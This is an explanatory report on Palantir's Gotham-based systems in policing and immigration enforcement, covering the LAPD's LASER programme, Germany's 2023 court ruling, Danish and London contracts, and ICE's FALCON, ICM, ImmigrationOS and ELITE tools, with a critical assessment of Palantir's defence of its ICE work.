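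Points for police contacts create a feedback loop. A high score gives officers a reason to look for someone, and each stop raises the score. One officer told Brayne about stopping a man for jaywalking one day and for not using a turn signal the next: "So that's two points." A man on parole who belongs to a gang would start with ten points. Ten such stops would raise his score to 20, as much as a violent record and a handgun arrest would together.

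The loop may have been weaker in practice. LAPD staff told the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General that only "quality" contacts counted, meaning encounters connected to an incident with a gun (*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, 2019). Under that rule, a jaywalking stop would not count. But the department had not written the definition down, and Brayne did her fieldwork years earlier, so stations could easily have counted contacts differently. Most people in the database had fewer than five recorded contacts, but several had between 20 and 45, which could outweigh everything else.

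The Inspector General found a more basic problem, which was that many officers ignored the points. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had a score of zero, apparently because detectives or patrol officers had simply recommended them. Of the 255 people with a detailed breakdown, 44% had no more than one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had none for a gun crime. Three of the eight areas the auditors visited had listed people arrested only for property crimes. A points system is supposed to limit officers' discretion, and some of Brayne's interviewees said the LAPD had adopted it partly to show that the department was not targeting people by race, but it can't do either if officers add names by other routes.

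The people marked as active in the database were 53% Hispanic, 31% Black and 15% white, close to the proportions among people arrested for violent crime. This suggests that the selection added little racial skew beyond that already in the arrest figures, but it cannot show whether the arrests were fair. The auditors also found that being on the list often had little effect. When officers went to check on or contact people, they failed to find them about 70% of the time.

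LASER also sent patrols to zones with a lot of gun crime, and Palantir's dashboards counted the hours that police cars spent there. In 2018 the total was 138,498 hours, of which 51% came from parked, empty cars. Three police areas each had a zone drawn around one of their own police buildings, so cars parked there counted as patrols. Those cars may have contributed up to a third of the city's total. Violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones that year and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of the 13 police areas compared.

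Some evidence supports LASER. In Newton, the first area to use it, homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. An evaluation listed in CEBCP's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*, a catalogue of policing research, compared small districts in Newton with others elsewhere in the city over the first ten months. It linked LASER to a significant reduction in gun crime in districts that received both parts of the programme. The comparison group makes this better evidence than any from New Orleans. However, Justice & Security Strategies, the firm that reported Newton's success, had helped design LASER and received about $413,000 of its grant money. LASER also included foot patrols and more CCTV, so the evaluation does not isolate the effect of Palantir's software.

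The LAPD suspended the chronic offender list in August 2018 and ended LASER in April 2019. Its spokesman said the data was "inconsistent", GovTech reported. The department kept Palantir. Training documents that BuzzFeed News published in 2020 showed officers how to search for people by race and sex, among other traits. According to Techdirt's *Palantir Presentations Show How The LAPD …* (2020), almost 5,000 people in the department had accounts, and in 2016 they ran 60,000 searches for more than 10,000 cases. That averages one search per account a month, so most account holders can't have relied on it daily. Techdirt also notes that violent crime in Los Angeles was about as common in 2019 as in 2009. As with the fall in New Orleans, this doesn't prove whether the software had an effect, because many other things affect crime.

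In Brayne's view, the points largely put numbers on judgements that officers had always made. She saw a bigger change in the number of people in the system who had never had any contact with the police. One network diagram showed a man with a high score surrounded by his relatives, lovers, colleagues and housemates, and officers could ask for an alert if any of them later came to the attention of the police. Plate readers record every passing car, and the department was also adding data on foreclosed homes. Ending LASER did not address the inclusion of these people, which results from joining the records.

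### Germany's Constitutional Court

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use their data. Both laws let the police automatically analyse their stored data to prevent serious crimes. Police in Hesse had used hessenDATA, a system built on Gotham, since 2017, but Hamburg had not yet used its power.

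Palantir stresses that its customers already have the data, but the German court did not consider this enough to justify analysing it. Police may have collected each record lawfully, but using it for a new purpose is a further intrusion, and combining it with other records can reveal things that no single record does. Police files also cover witnesses, victims and people who reported a crime. If someone witnesses a brawl and years later shares an address with a suspect, automated analysis could draw that person into an investigation.

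The court required the legislature to match the conditions for using the software to the severity of the intrusion, but did not ban the software itself. Police may run open-ended analyses on almost any data only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when specific facts point to a danger. A state can set a lower threshold if its law restricts the data and the methods. The laws of Hesse and Hamburg set few limits on either, and allowed analysis without a sufficiently specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse use its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

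Hesse passed a narrower version that summer. Bavaria created a legal basis for its own Palantir system, VeRA, in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in 2025. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), the group behind the first case, filed a complaint against Bavaria's law in July 2025, when its complaints against Hesse's new law and North Rhine-Westphalia's were still pending. In August 2026, Trapp (2026) asked in *Die Vermessung des Verdachts* what changes when software like Gotham helps determine what the state sees at all.

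### Denmark and Britain

Before Denmark could buy Palantir's software, its parliament had to pass an exemption from European data protection rules. In 2016 the country's national police and intelligence service signed a seven-year contract with Palantir, which led to POL-INTEL, a police system built on Gotham. According to procurement documents cited by The Verge, the police wanted to use licence-plate readings, CCTV and police reports to estimate how likely individuals were to commit terrorism.

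In London, the dispute was about the supplier. In May 2026 the office of Mayor Sadiq Khan blocked a £50 million contract between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police. The press called it an AI or software deal, which could mean Gotham or Foundry. Khan cited procurement rules, but his spokesperson also said that Londoners wanted public money to go to companies that "share the values of the city", according to *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract* (Sheera, 2026). The head of the Metropolitan Police said the decision would make London less safe. In June Khan approved a 12-month pilot worth £2 million.

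Palantir went to court, arguing that the mayor's office should not have considered its "values and ethics", according to Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’* (2026). Prinsley (2026) reported in *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* that the two sides settled in October and Khan backed down from the comments. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that British police are developing tools with Palantir that will let investigators use AI to analyse mobile phone data.

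## How does US immigration enforcement use Gotham, and does Palantir's defence hold up?

ICE's clearest use of Gotham was FALCON, a search and analysis system that Palantir adapted from it for Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch of ICE that pursues cross-border crimes such as drug smuggling. The Intercept's *Palantir Enables Immigration Agents to Access Information From the CIA* describes 2013 funding documents that explain how FALCON worked. Gotham searches across data sets at once, so when an agent looked up a person, FALCON returned every connected record it could reach. ICE expected the system to have access to more than four billion records. Agents could also follow a target's phone activity and GPS position on a live map.

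According to the same documents, the software let ICE share information with agencies including the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI. The documents don't show how often immigration agents received CIA data, or about whom. ICE did not answer when The Intercept asked what limits applied. In 2017 it also told someone who had requested its internal rules on FALCON that it had found none, although its reply suggested the search may have been incomplete.

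In 2014 ICE gave Palantir a $41 million contract to build Investigative Case Management (ICM), the system in the "Jim Doe" scenario. ICM gives agents access to records from the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, as well as ICE's own files on foreign students. According to The Intercept, a search can return a person's schooling, relatives, employer, phone records and home address. ICE required the system to handle at least 10,000 users at once. FALCON had almost 3,700 active users when ICE retired it in late 2022. ICM can also hold records on US citizens, because ICE investigates citizens for crimes too.

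Press reports describe ICM as a version of Gotham. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026), an ACLU article, quotes contract language that describes ICM only as based on "Palantir's proprietary solution". The evidence of a link to Gotham is therefore stronger for FALCON than for ICM.

### "We do not work for E.R.O."

ICE's other main branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), detains and deports people. The 2014 documents on ICM do not mention ERO. But according to a June 2016 privacy disclosure from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, ERO used ICM data to inform its civil cases, although it managed those cases in another system. Deportation is a civil matter in US law, so ICM was already supporting deportation cases before Donald Trump first took office.

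Palantir nevertheless distinguished sharply between the two branches. When The New York Times asked about the contract's renewal, a spokesperson replied, "We do not work for E.R.O." Fortune (2019) reported that Ryan Beiermeister, a Palantir product manager, made the same distinction at a conference in December 2019, saying that HSI was a "distinct group" with no responsibility for separating migrant families.

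An ICE plan from May 2017 shows HSI and ERO working together through ICM. The Intercept's *Peter Thiel's Palantir Was Used to Bust Relatives of Migrant Children* (2019) describes the operation, which ICE presented as a campaign against people who paid smugglers to bring children into the country. ICE recommended that agents record each unaccompanied child's arrival in ICM. If they learned enough about a parent or another relative, they were to send a linked case through ICM to a team of HSI agents and ERO officers near that person's home. The team would interview the relative, seek charges where it could, and arrest anyone it met who lacked legal status.

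ICE told The Intercept that the operation led to 443 arrests, 35 of them criminal, and 38 prosecutions for smuggling or for re-entering the country after deportation. So 92% of the arrests were not criminal. Prosecutions may outnumber criminal arrests because prosecutors later charged a few people whom ICE had first held on civil grounds. The figures don't show how many of the 443 people ICE would have found without ICM. OpenGlobalRights' *When technology facilitates ICE raids that violate rights, who is responsible?* argues that the arrests also made relatives afraid to come forward and left hundreds of children in detention, often for months.

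Palantir's statement was accurate about who had signed the contract but misleading about who used the software. HSI also carried out its own immigration raids. WNYC reported in *Data Company Directly Powers Immigration Raids in Workplace*, based on emails it had obtained, that an ICE supervisor told HSI staff preparing for workplace raids in New York in late 2017 to use a Palantir phone app. In August 2019, HSI led raids on chicken-processing plants in Mississippi in which ICE arrested about 680 workers. The following January, Karp acknowledged to CNBC that finding undocumented people was part of Palantir's work, though he called it a very small part.

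### ImmigrationOS and ELITE

Palantir dropped the distinction in 2025 and explained why on an internal wiki page, which 404 Media published in full as part of *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*. Palantir had spent three weeks with HSI on a prototype to help agents locate people who had received a final order of removal. To support ICE properly, Palantir wrote, it would have to take on work for ERO that was "substantially distinct from our historical scope".

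On 11 April 2025, ICE ordered ImmigrationOS for $30 million without inviting other bids, because it said the need was urgent and only Palantir could meet it. The system was meant to help ICE select people for arrest, track those who left the country voluntarily, and match detainees with beds and transport. A renewal in September brought its cost to about $60 million, according to The Washington Post's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations*. ImmigrationOS extends ICM, but the wiki page also mentions data-quality tools from Foundry, so it is not simply Gotham under a new name.

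These documents show what ICE ordered, but much less is public about what it received. ICE and Palantir have declined to say how many people ImmigrationOS tracks, which agencies supply its data, or what protects people from mistaken identity. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said the system covers border encounters and applications for asylum and benefits. The company says it does not track US citizens who are related to undocumented immigrants.

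More is known about ELITE, a Palantir app for deportation officers, because 404 Media's *'ELITE'* drew on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony. The app maps possible deportation targets. An officer can open a dossier on each one, with a photograph, date of birth and score for how likely the address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which people deal with for reasons unrelated to deportation.

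Officers can also use ELITE to choose a neighbourhood instead of a person. ICE agents testified that the app shows how many people in an area have an "immigration nexus", which Feng and Stanley say covers anyone who has dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalised citizens. A street with 50 such people might therefore have nobody ICE could lawfully deport. The count may help officers decide where to search, but it gives them no reason to suspect any particular person they meet there.

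DHS describes ELITE much more modestly in its inventory of AI systems. It says the tool produces "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard form, and is not supposed to be a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. DHS has therefore not classed it as "high impact", a label that would bring stricter risk checks. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out that DHS's account conflicts with the officers' testimony. Standardising addresses may be all that the AI component does, but the officers described using the whole app to decide where to go.

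It is unclear whether ICE could lawfully use the health agency's addresses in this way. If ELITE counts as a "matching program" under federal privacy law, the agencies need a formal agreement, and people must have a chance to check their data before the government acts against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of either, but could not establish that the law covers ELITE. Just Futures Law, a legal group that works with immigrants, has sued for communications, contracts and training material that might answer some of these questions, 404 Media reported.

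The DHS inventory also lists a Palantir program that uses generative AI to summarise, sort and translate tips sent to ICE. This could save staff a great deal of reading, but a summary that left out "I think" would present a neighbour's guess as fact. In October 2026 ICE also cancelled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for a system that tracks visa screening and chose Palantir's Foundry, according to Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*.

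### The lawsuit over observers in Maine

One morning in January 2026, Xenia Pantos was driving a car owned by Pantos's spouse, Carly Williams, and stopped in Portland, Maine, to watch immigration agents for a few minutes. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS phoned Williams. He warned her that people who did this were being put on a domestic terrorist watch list, according to *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026). In March, the couple drove back from Canada in Pantos's car, and a border officer asked Williams to describe her own car.

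The two joined a federal lawsuit that Protect Democracy, a legal non-profit, had filed in February for other observers. According to Protect Democracy's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), an agent told one of them, Elinor Hilton, that if she kept coming, "you are going to be on a domestic terrorist watchlist". The plaintiffs argue that the government collected their data and threatened them for exercising their right to free speech.

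The first evidence from government files became public in October, in Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026). According to the motion, the agent who made the call, J.C., gave Williams a label in an investigative database. The plaintiffs want the court to remove the label, which the public version blacks out, and archive her records in ICM and in TECS, a border-screening system. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) relays a Wired report that the agent tagged two other people in ICM as "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor". The plaintiffs counted six such profiles and the government counted eight, so there is little doubt that the records exist.

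Whether the agent was following a policy is disputed. The motion quotes the operation's command centre telling a team dealing with observers to "Take em home". It also quotes a DHS witness who testified that agents who lead observers to their homes are acting within their scope. The plaintiffs' lawyers selected these passages, and the evidence came from agents on only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine.

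The government argues that these were isolated incidents, that DHS policy prohibits them, and that they were not unconstitutional retaliation. A DHS spokesperson called the claim "meritless" and denied that the department runs a database of domestic terrorists. Judge John Woodcock refused an emergency order on 23 March because he could not yet tell whether the incidents reflected agency policy or the actions of a few agents, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem* (2026). As of 23 November, Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) listed no ruling on the October motion.

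The department's denial may be literally true. In an April letter to members of Congress, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, denied that ICE keeps a database of protesters or a "separate, standalone database" of people whom agents had encountered but not arrested. But he wrote that ICE keeps information from such encounters as an official government record. ICE doesn't need a separate database for this if an agent can create a profile in ICM, and the plaintiffs say such a profile led to Williams being stopped at the border.

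### Palantir's defence of its work for ICE

Palantir's best argument is that the government will enforce immigration law anyway, and will make more mistakes with bad software. The agencies already hold the records. A system that links those records can also restrict who opens each one and log every search, so in Palantir's view a country does not have to choose between privacy and security. The customer owns the data and decides how to use it, and voters choose the government that sets the policy, so a contractor that blocked a lawful policy would be putting its own politics above the voters'.

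The wiki page applies this argument to deportation. ICE's data was fragmented, and Palantir proposed to update records in near real time, whether the changes helped or hurt the person's case. If an immigrant won the right to stay the day before a planned arrest, an up-to-date record could prevent a wrongful arrest. Even a hostile article, *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, accepts that data analysis could be a legitimate part of immigration enforcement "in ordinary times".

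But an accurate record protects people only if the agency acts on it. Laura Rivera, a lawyer at Just Futures Law, told 404 Media that Palantir's talk of fair treatment "inverts the reality", and cited a Maryland father whom the government deported although courts had decided he could stay. Better data might have prevented this mistaken deportation. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that the government at first refused to help bring him back. More accurate records would not have changed that. When an agency is under pressure to make more arrests, better addresses also help it find people it would otherwise have left alone.

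The promised restrictions on access have not worked well for ELITE. ICE added more than 12,000 employees in a hiring surge, and new deportation officers could open the app before passing their background checks, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), which drew on interviews with ICE officials. One officer said it was among the first applications that recruits received. Palantir's software may well have enforced the permissions ICE chose, as it did for the FBI in the Griffith case, but those permissions were too loose. Palantir had also told its staff in 2025 that it was helping ICE update its privacy assessments, but ICE never published one for ELITE. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus's request for comment.

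The claim that Palantir only supplies a tool is harder to assess. Feng and Stanley hold the Trump administration ultimately responsible, and note that nobody would blame Microsoft if border officers kept their lists in Excel. They consider a supplier more culpable if it created the demand for its product, custom-built it, had few capable competitors, or tailored it to abusive methods. ImmigrationOS was custom work, and ICE said that no other company could provide it, though ICE needed to say so to avoid competitive bidding. The evidence on whether Palantir created the demand is mixed. According to the wiki page, HSI's leaders approached Palantir in late 2024, but Palantir had spent the previous years telling them that replacing FALCON was hurting their operations.

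### The "master list" dispute

In April 2025, Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was building a "master database" to track immigrants that would probably run on Palantir's software. CNN then reported that Palantir was involved. A whistleblower told Representative Gerry Connolly that the database would use Social Security, tax and health records, which cover nearly everyone in the country. Some critics concluded that Palantir was compiling a master list of Americans. Palantir denied this.

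This version overstates what Palantir holds, because customers keep their own data and none of these reports shows that the company has a combined file on the population. But a government agency can use the software to combine records that other agencies collected for different purposes, as ICE did with health-agency addresses in ELITE. Congress tried to limit such consolidation in the Privacy Act of 1974, and Feng and Stanley argue that consolidation makes misuse more likely. Palantir's denial does not address that concern, because the risk to a citizen whose records are in the system is much the same whether the government or its contractor owns the file.

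### What Palantir will refuse

Palantir says it turns down some work, and its best example was its refusal to work for ERO. In a 2020 letter to Amnesty International, its privacy director, Courtney Bowman, wrote that Palantir had limited its contracts to HSI because it shared Amnesty's concern about human-rights violations against migrants and "disproportionate immigration enforcement inside the U.S." Five years later, Palantir accepted work for ERO. It told Amnesty in a second letter, in July 2025, that it was "not an oversight authority entrusted with scrutinizing or questioning executive branch actors".

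Palantir can decline a contract without vetoing immigration policy, as its earlier refusal shows, though it is right that nobody elected it to wield a veto. Executives defended the change by pointing to voters' views on the border and to Trump's order that HSI prioritise immigration. Neither reduces the risks Bowman described, and the wiki page includes a warning to staff that "there will be failures in the removal operations process". Amnesty has called on the company to stop its work for the deportation programme immediately, citing United Nations principles on business and human rights.

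Palantir's defence did not persuade all of its employees. Brianna Katherine Martin, who had worked on US government strategy, left in May 2025 because Palantir was expanding its work for ICE. Thirteen former employees, a tiny number for a company with thousands of staff, signed a public letter accusing Palantir's leaders of being "complicit" in "normalizing authoritarianism". The Washington Post reported that some current employees were also discussing whether Palantir should end the contract if ICE used the software for extrajudicial actions.

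Palantir had also weakened a written commitment that they might have cited. Until March 2025, its code of conduct ruled out unfair treatment based on traits including race, national origin and citizenship. The new version refers only to characteristics protected by law. A person familiar with the change told the Post that it was a response to Trump's orders on diversity programmes and had nothing to do with ICE.

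Karp told Wired in 2025 that he had "pulled things" that broke the company's code and would do so again, but he denied that the immigration software did. In November 2026 he told Politico that he agreed with Trump that the crackdown had gone too far, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). Trump had already admitted this, so the remark is weak evidence that Palantir would refuse work that a president still wanted.
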